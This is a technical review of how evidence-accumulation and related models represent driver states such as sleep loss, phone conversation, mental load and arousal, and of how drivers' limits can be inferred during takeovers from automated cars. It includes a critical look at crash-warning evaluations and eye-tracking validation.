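Later laboratory work supports a lower drift after sleep loss, but not in every task. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026) reports that drift fell after a night without sleep only in the most demanding task, a choice between two responses, and stayed low after three hours of recovery sleep. The lack of an effect in simpler tasks fits poorly with the vigilance results. Some studies also find that the boundary widens with sleep loss, but in this study it narrowed after the recovery sleep, which the researchers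 interpreted as a sign of impulsiveness.

If sleep loss lowers both drift and boundary, a driver's average braking response time can stay the same while very late responses become more common. For example, in a one-boundary model with a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1, the mean decision time is 0.5 s and the standard deviation is 0.35 s. Lowering the drift to 1.6 and the boundary to 0.8 leaves the mean at 0.5 s but raises the standard deviation to 0.44 s.

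It is also unclear whether drift measured beforehand can identify the people whom sleep loss will affect most. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* describes adolescents who slept too little over two separate periods. Their initial drift did not predict how fast lapses built up in the first period, but it did predict how that rate changed from the first period to the second.

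*Fluctuations in Alertness and Sustained Attention* (Gunzelmann, Moore and colleagues, 2009) offers a rival explanation in which fatigue interrupts thinking for moments at a time, with no change in drift needed. It models the driver in ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind in which behaviour comes from if-then rules that take about 50 ms each. Four rules make up one steering update: look at a point just ahead, look at a point far ahead, adjust the controls, and check whether the car is stable. Fatigue lowers each rule's usefulness value. When even the best rule falls below a threshold, nothing happens for 50 ms, a pause called a microlapse. Extra effort lowers the threshold, so fewer microlapses occur but poorer rules sometimes run.

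A model with a lower drift and a model with microlapses predict equivalent response times on the vigilance test, whether people miss whole nights of sleep, work simulated shifts or sleep too little for many days. The test therefore cannot show which model describes a tired driver.

Gunzelmann and colleagues applied their laboratory model to driving without adjusting it. The fatigue values came from a sustained-attention task over 88 hours without sleep. They simulated 200 ten-minute drives at each of four levels of sleep loss, with the simulated driver controlling only the steering. Most of the time it drove nearly as well as before, but large errors became more common. After 48 hours awake, the car was partly outside its lane more than twice as often as at the start. After 72 hours, it was a whole lane's width off course 3 per cent of the time, or about 18 seconds in each drive.

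The 2011 sequel, *Sleep loss and driver performance*, compared the predictions with human driving in more detail. The model reproduced the general trends, but it drove worse than people when rested, and its driving deteriorated less than theirs without sleep. The model was not refitted to the drivers, which made this a stricter test.

*Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* reports that people driving on a real road after a night without sleep were three times as likely to deviate from the centre of the lane as when rested, and that their rate of lane departures grew the longer they drove. The 2009 model does not reproduce these effects well. In its simulations, one night without sleep hardly increased the time spent outside the lane, and fatigue could not build up during a drive because the constant work of steering kept the values of the rules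 from sinking further.

*The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* (2022) found that deviation from the lane centre in a simulator increased with sleep loss, and was smallest at 17:00 and largest at 09:00. Such results show that tired people steer worse, but the extra deviation could result from a lower drift rate, microlapses, less frequent looks at the road, or a combination of these.

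The evidence for a link between drift and fatigue in braking is therefore indirect. It combines the vigilance results with Ratcliff and Strayer's finding that drift in the vigilance test correlates with drift in the driving tasks. Bontje and colleagues list the main findings of the 28 traffic publications, and none of those findings concerns sleep loss.

### Conversation and mental load

To study distraction, Ratcliff and Strayer reanalysed recordings from a braking experiment in which Cooper and Strayer had tested 19 students in a simulator over four days. The students followed a car that braked at random times, and they sometimes talked on a hands-free phone while driving, about subjects that interested them. They could keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so any effect of the phone had to come from the conversation.

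| | Driving only | Driving and talking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth of responses, upper limit | 725 ms | 766 ms | 41 ms |
| Mean | 1,060 ms | 1,194 ms | 134 ms |
| Slowest tenth of responses, lower limit | 1,552 ms | 1,804 ms | 252 ms |

At 25 m/s, the delay adds about 1 m of travel for the fast responses and more than 6 m for the slow ones. Ratcliff and Strayer fitted each student separately and attributed about 30 ms of the average slowing to non-decision time and the other 100 ms to a lower drift rate. However, they had to fix the boundary in every fit, so a change in caution would also have appeared as a change in drift rate.

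Their final analysis relied on two ratios that the data can determine. Conversation raised the ratio of boundary to drift but left the ratio of drift to its variability unchanged. A higher boundary alone would explain both results, whereas a lower drift would explain them only if its variability fell by the same proportion. The argument for a higher boundary is still weak, because such fits estimate drift variability less well than any other parameter, and the students gave about 107 responses each without the phone, compared with about 510 with it. Sleep loss does lower the ratio of drift to its variability, so it may slow drivers in a different way than conversation does.

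Ratcliff and Strayer prefer the explanation that conversation slows the accumulation of evidence, and they support it with other experiments. Drivers on the phone were half as likely to recognise objects they had looked at, and their brain response to brake lights was weaker. These findings make slower accumulation plausible, but the drivers may also have become more cautious.

A further complication is that drivers on the phone tend to follow at a greater distance, which Ratcliff and Strayer treat as a possible sign of caution. The greater distance also weakens the evidence, because at the same closing speed a car 25 per cent further away produces an inverse tau 20 per cent smaller. Their one-boundary model does not include looming, so if the students kept a longer gap while they talked, part of the apparent change in the driver would come from the gap.

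Tillman and colleagues (2017) and Castro and colleagues (2019, 2023) also applied accumulation models to distracted drivers. Bontje and colleagues left these studies out of their review because it excludes studies of secondary tasks, such as responding to a detection signal while driving. A detection task produces many more responses per hour than braking does, and the experimenter controls when each signal appears. But the signal does not loom, and missing it has no consequences for the car. A parameter that changes in the detection task may also change in braking, but this needs to be tested separately, because drift correlated only moderately even between two versions of the same driving situation.

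The strongest evidence on mental load comes from pedestrians. For the road-crossing experiment with a counting task described earlier, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to each person separately and tested versions in which load affected different parts of it, including the noise. According to Bontje and colleagues, the best version was one in which load weakened the response to the evidence, and the EEG recordings supported it.

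A weaker response to the evidence has more specific effects than a general slowing. If counting multiplies the drift by 0.7, a drift of 0.8 for a safe gap becomes 0.56 and a drift of −0.4 for a dangerous one becomes −0.28. Drivers would then be less likely to accept the safe gap and more likely to accept the dangerous one. Greater caution would have the opposite effect, because it gives the evidence more time to separate good gaps from bad ones. An experiment with both kinds of gap can therefore distinguish a weaker response from greater caution, which an experiment with only braking responses cannot.

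This study comes closest to meeting all the requirements. The researchers switched the state on and off in the same people, compared several parameters that might have changed, and checked the result against a signal they had not used to fit the model. However, it is a single laboratory study, and counting is a purer load than a conversation, which a driver can interrupt when the traffic gets difficult.

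### Arousal, hurry and age

Arousal can mean the slow change in alertness over a day or the surge that accompanies a single decision. de Gee, Colizoli and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems*, studied the surge, using pupil widening as a marker. Participants looked for a faint pattern in visual noise and answered yes or no. The pattern was present half of the time, yet most people were biased towards "no". When their pupils widened more, the bias shrank, and in one group it almost disappeared. The same relationship appeared in an earlier data set, in a task with faint sounds and in a task with moving dots, each with 14 to 24 people.

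De Gee and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model to the main task. Larger pupil responses went with a smaller bias in the drift, a constant that the model adds regardless of the evidence. For example, with a drift of +1 when the pattern is present and −1 when it is absent, boundaries at ±1 and a bias of −0.3, a person says "yes" to 80 per cent of the patterns and 7 per cent of the blanks. Removing the bias raises these figures to 88 and 12 per cent, but the person is no better overall at telling patterns from blanks. The researchers found no consistent link between pupil response and sensitivity.

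In the braking models, the equivalent of this bias would be the offset M, which the models subtract from the evidence at every moment. A surge of arousal might then make a driver less reluctant to brake without making looming any clearer. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 28 traffic publications checks a fitted parameter against pupil size. Doing so on the road would be difficult because pupils also respond to headlights, tunnels and sunshine.

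In the pupil study, the researchers observed surges of arousal but did not cause them, so something else, such as how engaged a person was on a given trial, could have changed both the pupil and the bias. They also found no robust link between bias and pupil size before the decision. The result therefore applies to brief arousal and gives no reason to infer a sleepy driver's general state from the same parameter.

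The effect of hurrying is better known. In the dot experiment by Dutilh and colleagues, students who had to respond quickly averaged 0.49 s on the easy trials and were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 0.63 s and 95 per cent when they aimed for accuracy. Many laboratory studies have found that a lower boundary explains most of such an effect, but other parameters usually change too. Earlier validation studies that Dutilh and colleagues describe found that instructions to be careful also lengthened the estimated non-decision time and, in one case, changed the drift.

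Vanunu and Ratcliff (2023) studied speed stress with a diffusion model in a driving simulator, and Ratcliff and Vanunu (2022) used the same approach to study age. Bontje and colleagues classify both as studies that relate the parameters to conditions of the task or the participant, not to the traffic situation. This limits their use in a driver model. A hurried driver usually follows more closely, so looming is stronger as soon as the car ahead brakes. If the model leaves out looming, the effect of the shorter gap may appear as a change in the driver's parameters.

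Age poses a different problem because a researcher cannot vary it at will in the same person. An older driver who brakes later than a younger one may need more evidence, take in evidence more slowly, or take longer to move the foot. Psychologists adopted accumulation models to separate such possibilities, and in laboratory memory tasks two different models have led to the same conclusion about the effects of ageing. But older and younger drivers also differ in eyesight, experience and the gaps they choose, so a difference in a parameter between age groups does not by itself show that ageing caused it.

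### How firmly each mapping stands

| State | Parameter that changed | Where researchers tested it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Lower drift, relative to its variability | Vigilance test, two-choice task | No direct test in braking; microlapses predict the same vigilance times |
| Sleep loss | Boundary, in either direction | Laboratory tasks | Results conflict |
| Phone conversation | Higher boundary, lower drift or both, and longer non-decision time | One braking experiment | The model cannot separate boundary from drift |
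| Counting | Weaker response to the evidence | One pedestrian experiment with EEG | No replication, no driving |
| Brief arousal | Less bias in the drift | Several laboratory tasks by one group | No driving, no manipulation of arousal |
| Speed instructions | Lower boundary, often with non-decision time or drift | Many laboratory tasks | Several parameters move together |

Only the effects of sleep loss on drift and of speed instructions on the boundary have support from more than one research group, and the evidence for both comes mainly from button-press tasks. Sleep loss and speed instructions may each change at least one other parameter as well, so lowering only the drift may not be enough to model a tired driver.

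How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the model is used for. If a simulation only has to reproduce late braking behind a car that slows down as it did in the experiment, raising the boundary or lowering the drift will represent a driver on the phone equally well. At a junction, both versions take longer to decide, but the higher boundary leads to better gap choices and the lower drift to worse ones. A safety test could therefore show phoning to be safer or more dangerous, depending on the version used.

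An experiment to decide between these explanations would have the same people brake behind a car and choose gaps in one session, with and without the conversation, at a constant following distance. The researchers would use the gap choices to estimate the changes in drift and boundary, since having both right and wrong answers makes it possible to separate the two, and then predict the braking times from those estimates. The same design would work with rested and sleep-deprived drivers, with a vigilance test before and after each drive as an independent measure of alertness.

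## Inferring a driver's state during takeover

A sleep-deprived driver stays in much the same state for hours, so one set of parameters can describe a whole drive. During a takeover, though, the driver's state changes within seconds. Someone who was reading while the car drove itself has to look up, find the hazard, put down the book and start steering. *Highly automated driving* describes a brain-scanning study in which takeovers raised activity in areas for vision, movement preparation and executive control, compared with uninterrupted automated driving. A model with fixed parameters gives the driver who was reading the same eyesight, caution and delay one second after the takeover as ten seconds after it.

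Drivers can also begin the takeover in different states. VTTI (2017), a transport institute at Virginia Tech, distinguishes drivers who stop monitoring the road because nothing on it seems to need attention from drivers whose arousal has dropped. It suggests modelling low arousal as slower evidence accumulation.

In *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, McDonald, Alambeigi, Engström and colleagues (2019) reviewed takeover experiments and found that drivers respond to emergencies after automated driving much as they do in manual driving, but later. They concluded that existing braking and steering models may apply to takeovers, and that evidence accumulation is a promising way to represent the effects of time pressure, secondary tasks and fatigue.

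### Evidence accumulation after a takeover request

A takeover request is a car's signal to the driver to resume control. It sets a deadline, which the braking models described earlier do not have. *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) used a simulator study in which drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet until the request came, 3, 6 or 9 s before the hazard. When they had more time, some took over while the image of the vehicle ahead was still expanding too slowly for people to detect, so looming cannot explain those responses.

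The model therefore starts the decision boundary at 1 when the request sounds and lowers it by an amount s every second. It is a race model, with one running total for braking and one for steering. Without looming, noise or leak, a total that starts at a₀ stays there, and the driver responds when the boundary has dropped to that level, after

(1 − a₀) / s seconds.

Dinparastdjadid proposed a₀ as a measure of situation awareness, meaning how well the driver understands the traffic when the takeover request sounds. But a₀ cannot be inferred from response time alone. A driver with a₀ = 0.2 and s = 0.4, who seems poorly informed and in a hurry, responds after 2 s, and so does a driver with a₀ = 0.6 and s = 0.2, who seems well informed and calm.

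The same problem appeared in the real data. Dinparastdjadid fitted 235 takeovers one at a time, estimating three parameters from the takeover time and the choice between braking and steering. Two quite different sets of parameter values reproduced the same takeover, and Dinparastdjadid advises against using the estimates to judge how the experimental conditions affected drivers. The model chose the right control in 96 per cent of the accepted simulations, but this measures fit, because the fitting procedure had used the driver's choice to select those simulations.

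*Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues) reduces this freedom by fixing in advance which parameter each factor can change. In a simulator, 64 drivers each took over eight times before roadworks, with different speeds, lighting and street-light spacing between takeovers. Half of the drivers were novices. Half of the novices and half of the other drivers read that the automation had needed nine human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, while the rest read that it had needed two. The model lets the driving environment change the drift, experience change the boundary, and the reliability briefing change non-decision time.

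This model's average error was 0.076 s, compared with 0.251 s for a drift-diffusion model without these factors and 0.216 s for one in which they all changed the drift. The researchers calculated these errors on the same takeovers they used for fitting. They did not test a version that swapped the roles of experience and reliability, so the comparison shows that spreading the factors over several parameters improves the fit, but not that each factor is assigned to the right parameter.

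The researchers' own data suggest that experience could instead affect the drift rate. Before fitting the drift-diffusion model, they analysed how risky the drivers had rated each drive. Only experience had a statistically significant effect, with experienced drivers perceiving less risk. If perceived risk increases the drift rate, as the model assumes for speed and lighting, experienced drivers should accumulate evidence more slowly, which would delay their responses much as a higher boundary does.

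Speed has a similar problem, because faster drivers had a much closer deadline. The request always came 150 m before the roadworks, which is 13.5 s away at 40 km/h but 5.4 s away at 100 km/h. Sheng and colleagues attribute the faster drivers' quicker responses to a higher drift, but in Dinparastdjadid's model a faster-falling boundary could explain them.

### Trust, awareness and fatigue

A questionnaire can provide a check on the inferred state that does not depend on response times. In *Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* (2025), Wei, McDonald and colleagues fitted an active inference model to simulator takeovers and compared its parameters with drivers' ratings of their trust, situation awareness and cognitive fatigue.

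In a model of this kind, the driver holds beliefs about how likely each observation is in each state of the world. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a takeover is necessary, and then sees the gap to the car ahead shrink. If the driver believes this happens 90 per cent of the time when a takeover is necessary and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, one look raises the probability to 90 per cent. With vaguer beliefs of 70 and 30 per cent, one look raises it only to 70 per cent, and the driver must see the gap shrink on three looks to pass 90 per cent.

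Drivers who reported more cognitive fatigue had vaguer beliefs, and so were less certain whether they needed to take over. Drivers with better situation awareness had more precise beliefs about the present situation and how it would change. Drivers with higher trust had beliefs that allowed more variation in the conditions belonging to a given state. A related 2023 analysis found that trust correlated mainly with the parameters that affect how fast perceptual evidence accumulates. These parameters also correlated with the driver's age, so age could account for part of the link with trust.

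Comparing many parameters with several ratings will produce some correlations by chance. If a model had 20 parameters and the researchers compared each with four ratings, a conventional 5 per cent significance test would produce about four false findings in 80 comparisons. Wei and his co-workers reduced this risk with a statistical method that starts by assuming that many possible links are zero.

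The fatigue result agrees with the laboratory finding that sleep loss lowers the drift rate, since vague beliefs make each observation weaker evidence. But the cognitive fatigue that drivers report differs from sleep loss, and a correlation between people does not show what happens when one person gets tired. A rating of a whole drive or event also cannot show changes within a takeover.

Trust may matter before the automation asks the driver to take over. In UW–Madison's *What were they thinking*, drivers who chose to take over without being asked reported lower trust and looked more at the control that switches off the automation. An experiment that measures only responses to requests leaves out the decision to take over unprompted.

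Sun and colleagues also link fatigue to higher inferred uncertainty, but they cite a 2023 review by Sprajcer, Dawson and colleagues of whether prior sleep duration can be used to detect impaired driving. Evidence that people drive worse after too little sleep would not show which model parameter changes. The correlations with self-reported fatigue that Wei and his co-workers found are more relevant to the claim, although they used a different model.

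### A simulated driver with limits

Sun and colleagues go further than either group by estimating the driver's parameters again and again while the takeover is under way. Their simulated driver has the four parameters mentioned at the start of the report. Two of them set the perceptual noise, which is the error in judging the distance r to another vehicle. Its standard deviation is

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σ_max),

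where σ₀ is the noise at close range, σ_max is its upper limit, and the model chooses k so that the noise reaches this limit at 150 m. With σ₀ = 0.5 m and σ_max = 3 m, the typical error is 0.6 m at 20 m, 1.1 m at 50 m and 2.0 m at 100 m. The simulated driver smooths these noisy observations with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

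Looming aversion is a tendency to treat fast-approaching objects as urgent threats. The simulated driver loses

c tanh(inverse tau)

points at every tenth of a second while the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing. The parameter c ranges from 0 to 10. At a time-to-collision of 4 s, inverse tau is 0.25, so a driver with c = 1 loses about 0.24 points per step and a driver with c = 10 loses 2.4. Since a crash costs 8 points, the second driver loses as much in a third of a second of mild looming as in a collision, apart from the 100 points that a crash forfeits by ending the drive before the destination.

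The simulation queues each steering or pedal command and executes it after an action delay, d, of up to 2 s.

A neural network learned to drive with these limits by trial and error on simulated straight motorways. It first practised for 50 million steps without the limits, with rewards for making progress, staying near the middle of the lane and keeping close to 100 km/h. For another 50 million steps, the training program gave the network new random values of the four parameters every half second. The same network can therefore imitate a sharp-eyed driver with no delay or a hesitant one who misjudges distances, and can switch between them within a drive. It never learned from recordings of people, so human behaviour affects the model only when the program estimates the parameters.

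### Estimating the parameters from half a second of driving

The estimation uses a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about a hidden state and favours those that best explain what happens. Sun and colleagues use 20 guesses, each a combination of the four parameters. For every half second of real driving, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It changes each guess slightly at random, because the driver's state may have changed.
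2. It places the simulated driver in the situation at the start of the half second and lets it drive with each guess in turn.
3. It compares the simulated and real paths, and gives more weight to the guesses that came closer.
4. It takes the weighted average as the current estimate. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones.
5. It uses the estimate to simulate the next 3 s, and issues a warning if the simulated car crashes.

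Suppose three guesses put the delay at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6 s, and their fits have the ratio 1 : 3 : 2 at each of the five steps in the half second. An ordinary Bayesian update would multiply the five fits together, so the ratio would become 1 : 243 : 32 and 0.8 s would get 88 per cent of the weight. Sun and colleagues take the geometric mean, which keeps the ratio at 1 : 3 : 2 and gives 0.8 s half of the weight. The estimate is then 0.97 s instead of 0.89 s. Using the geometric mean makes the filter's estimate less likely to change sharply after one odd movement, but also slower to respond to a real change.

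A half-second window is short for measuring a delay of up to 2 s. If the delay is longer than the window, the car executes only commands issued before the window began. Unless the simulation includes those waiting commands, delays of 0.8 s and 1.6 s produce the same half second of driving, and only earlier windows can help tell them apart. Twenty guesses also cover four parameters thinly, since trying every combination of just two values for each would take 16.

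The model also assumes that drivers differ in only one reward, looming aversion. Some drivers prefer to pass roadworks at 60 km/h, but the simulated driver always aims for 100. The filter can fit slow driving only by adjusting perception, looming aversion or delay, so a deliberate preference may look like a mental limit.

### Forty-one drivers and 1,312 takeovers

To test the method, Sun and colleagues put 41 people in a full-size car cockpit surrounded by projected traffic. The automated car travelled at 100 km/h in the leftmost lane of a motorway with four lanes in each direction, and roadworks blocked the lane ahead. Drivers had to brake and move into the next lane, where other vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 s before the car would reach the roadworks. Until then, drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book.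 Each person took over 32 times, and roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a crash.

In one crash, the driver took control 190 m before the roadworks, drove straight on for 100 m and then changed lanes. A vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane hit the car 9.4 s after the takeover. The model first predicted the crash 2.6 s before it happened, 0.8 s earlier than a version whose simulated driver had no limits.

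In this episode, the estimates of looming aversion and delay were high at the takeover and then fell. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the driver concentrating on the roadworks and then settling in. The filter may cause part of the fall, because its guesses start out spread evenly over the permitted ranges. The first averages therefore lie near the middle, at about 5 for looming aversion and 1 s for delay, whatever the driver is like. The error in the predicted position also took about 4 s to settle within 3 m, although the method is meant for the first seconds after a takeover.

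Shortly before the crash, the estimates of close-range noise and delay rose again. The researchers explain that the driver misjudged the vehicle behind and pressed the accelerator too late and too lightly.

### What the crash warnings show

To evaluate the warnings, Sun and colleagues chose 200 of the crashes at random. They counted a warning as successful if the method first predicted a crash at least 0.5 s before it happened, and also reported results for longer lead times:

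| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver with re-estimated limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and heading | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

A warning 2 s ahead gives a driver time to respond, so the gap in the last column is large enough to matter in practice. But the evaluation includes only takeovers that ended in a crash, so a device that sounded an alarm at every takeover would score 100 per cent in all three columns.

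Whether the method is usable would depend on how often it warns when no crash follows. About 960 of the 1,312 takeovers ended safely. If the method warned in a tenth of those and its hit rate held across all the crashes, about three warnings in four would be correct. Crashes are much rarer on real roads. If one takeover in 1,000 ended in a crash, only about one warning in 110 would be correct, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

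The scoring rule makes this more serious, because it uses the time of the first warning without checking that the crash came within the predicted 3 s. A false alarm 7 s before an unrelated crash counts as a success. A method that made ten predictions a second and gave a warning at random in 1 per cent of them would have a 59 per cent chance of scoring a hit during a takeover that lasted 9.4 s before the crash. Real errors come in clusters, so the figure for an actual method would differ, but a hit rate alone cannot distinguish a method that detects coming crashes from one that predicts them too readily.

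The simulated driver with limits may well have such a tendency. It perceives distances badly and reacts late, so it will crash more often in simulation than one that sees everything exactly and responds at once. The driver without limits learned to avoid crashes, so it predicts them poorly.

The comparison also doesn't test the new part of the method, which is re-estimating the driver's limits during the takeover. No version had perceptual noise, looming aversion and delay fixed at typical values, so the improvement could come from including those limits at all, and re-estimating them might add little. Testing a version with fixed limits on the same 200 crashes, and all versions on the safe takeovers, would answer both questions.

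### Comparing the estimates with eye movements

Sun and colleagues also checked their estimates against eye-tracking data, which the filter does not use. They marked moments when a parameter was in the top tenth of its values for that session and joined neighbouring moments into segments. They did the same for unusual eye behaviour, and counted a parameter segment as matched if it overlapped at all with an eye-tracking segment.

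For perceptual noise, they looked for unusually scattered or concentrated gaze and for short or unstable fixations. On average, more than 75 per cent of the noise segments matched an eye-tracking segment, but about half of the eye-tracking segments had no matching noise segment. For looming aversion, they looked for fast eye movements and rapid changes in pupil size. About 66 per cent of the looming-aversion segments had a match, and about 40 per cent of the eye-tracking segments had none.

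These rates mean little unless we know how many matches would occur by chance, which the researchers do not report. One of their rules for noise flags any moment when gaze entropy, a measure of how scattered the gaze is, lies in the bottom 10 or top 25 per cent of its values, so it flags about 35 per cent of the recording. They calculated two kinds of entropy, and if these were unrelated, the rule would flag about 58 per cent of the recording, even before adding the fixation rules.

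To see how easily matches arise, imagine that flagged eye behaviour comes in regular blocks, one in every 40 frames of the recording, and that parameter segments fall at random:

| Share of recording with flagged eye behaviour | Random 5-frame segment finds a match | Random 10-frame segment finds a match |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (14 of every 40 frames) | 45% | 58% |
| 60% (24 of every 40 frames) | 70% | 83% |

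In the second row, random 5-frame segments covering a tenth of the recording would also leave about 57 per cent of the eye-tracking blocks unmatched. Both figures are close to what the researchers found for perceptual noise. The example shows that the published rates are compatible with estimates unrelated to the driver's eyes. It doesn't prove that the matches were accidental, because the real blocks were less regular and smoothing changed their lengths.

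The result for looming aversion is somewhat harder to explain by chance, because its rules flag less of the recording. Fast eye movements account for 10 per cent of it by construction, and pupil changes for about 13 per cent if they follow a normal distribution. With 9 flagged frames in every 40, a random 10-frame segment would contain a match 45 per cent of the time, and a 20-frame segment 70 per cent. Researchers could calculate the real chance rate by shifting each eye-tracking record by a random interval and recounting the matches.

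The manoeuvre itself could explain even a match rate well above chance. A driver who changes lanes looks at the mirrors, which scatters the gaze, and also steers and brakes, which changes the estimates. The scattered gaze and the changed estimates would then coincide whether or not the driver's perception had become less precise.

The experiment allowed a more direct test. If the parameters track the driver's state, drivers who had just been reading should have a longer action delay or more perceptual noise than drivers who had been watching the road. Sun and colleagues report that match rates hardly differed between the secondary tasks, but they don't report whether the parameter values differed. They also had no eye-tracking measure for action delay, one of the two parameters that their account of the example crash depends on.

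The study's sample limits how far its results apply to other drivers. Participants were aged 20 to 35, with an average age of 23, and had slept normally the night before, so the study did not test fatigue. They also met the same roadworks 32 times, and McDonald and colleagues list repeated exposure among the factors that change takeover time. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, note that older drivers often perform worse after a takeover request. Their experiment compared 35 young and 35 older people, and a similar comparison would be a good way to test whether the estimates apply to a different population.

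Drivers waking from sleep would be a harder test. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulator's seat reclined to 45 degrees during automated driving, and a voice told drivers whether they were allowed to sleep. At the takeover request, the seat returned upright and drivers had 30 s to take over. Their state should change more in that time than that of a rested student looking up from a game, and the researcher would know which drivers had been allowed to sleep.

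### Aiming a warning at the cause

In a simulator study of general takeover warnings, UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports a collision probability of 6 per cent with timely warnings and up to 52 per cent without them. Sun and colleagues also want the car to respond to the cause of the danger. If perceptual noise rises, they suggest simplifying the displays and recommending larger safety margins. If delay rises, the car could keep automated control a little longer, hold back the accelerator or prepare the brakes. For a driver with strong looming aversion, they suggest clearer spatial references and less visual clutter.

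Their example shows how this can go wrong. The estimated delay was rising before the crash, so the car might have held back the accelerator. But the danger came from behind, and the driver's mistake was to accelerate too little. Suppose the car is moving at 15 m/s and a vehicle 25 m behind it is approaching at 22.2 m/s without braking. If the driver immediately accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 13 m before the speeds match, and there is no collision. If the car first blocks the accelerator for 2 s, the gap would have to shrink by more than 27 m before the speeds match, so the vehicle behind hits the car. Even a correct estimate of delay would lead to the wrong response, because the right response depends on where the threat is.

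Such assistance could also distort the next estimate. The filter compares simulated paths with the real car's path. If the assistance system holds back the accelerator, the car speeds up late, and the filter would overestimate the driver's delay. This could prompt the system to keep intervening. To avoid this, the simulation would have to include every action of the assistance system, or the filter would have to use the driver's pedal and steering inputs instead of the car's path. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested assistance that acts on the estimates, and list it as future work.

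How accurate the estimate of the driver's state must be depends on how much harm a wrong response does. Suppose a general warning prevents 40 of every 100 crashes, while targeted help prevents 60 if it addresses the true cause but adds 20 if it does not. Targeted help is then better only if the system identifies the cause correctly more than 75% of the time. Simplifying a display does little harm when the diagnosis is wrong, so a fairly uncertain estimate could justify it, but blocking the accelerator or delaying the handover would need a much more reliable one.

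Sheng and colleagues recommend teaching novices to set steadier criteria for taking over, because novices had a lower boundary in the fitted model. That advice depends on the modelling choice to let experience affect only the boundary. If novices instead perceive more risk, as their ratings suggest, practice in judging hazards might help them more.

A car could also infer characteristics that stay the same between drives. *Personalizing Driver Safety Interfaces via Driver Cognitive Factors Inference* (2024) proposes learning individual drivers' cognitive characteristics from how they drive and adapting safety interfaces to them. Such a system could draw on many hours of driving instead of half a second. It could not detect whether an attentive driver has just picked up a phone, but it could give the particle filter a better starting point than the middle of each range.
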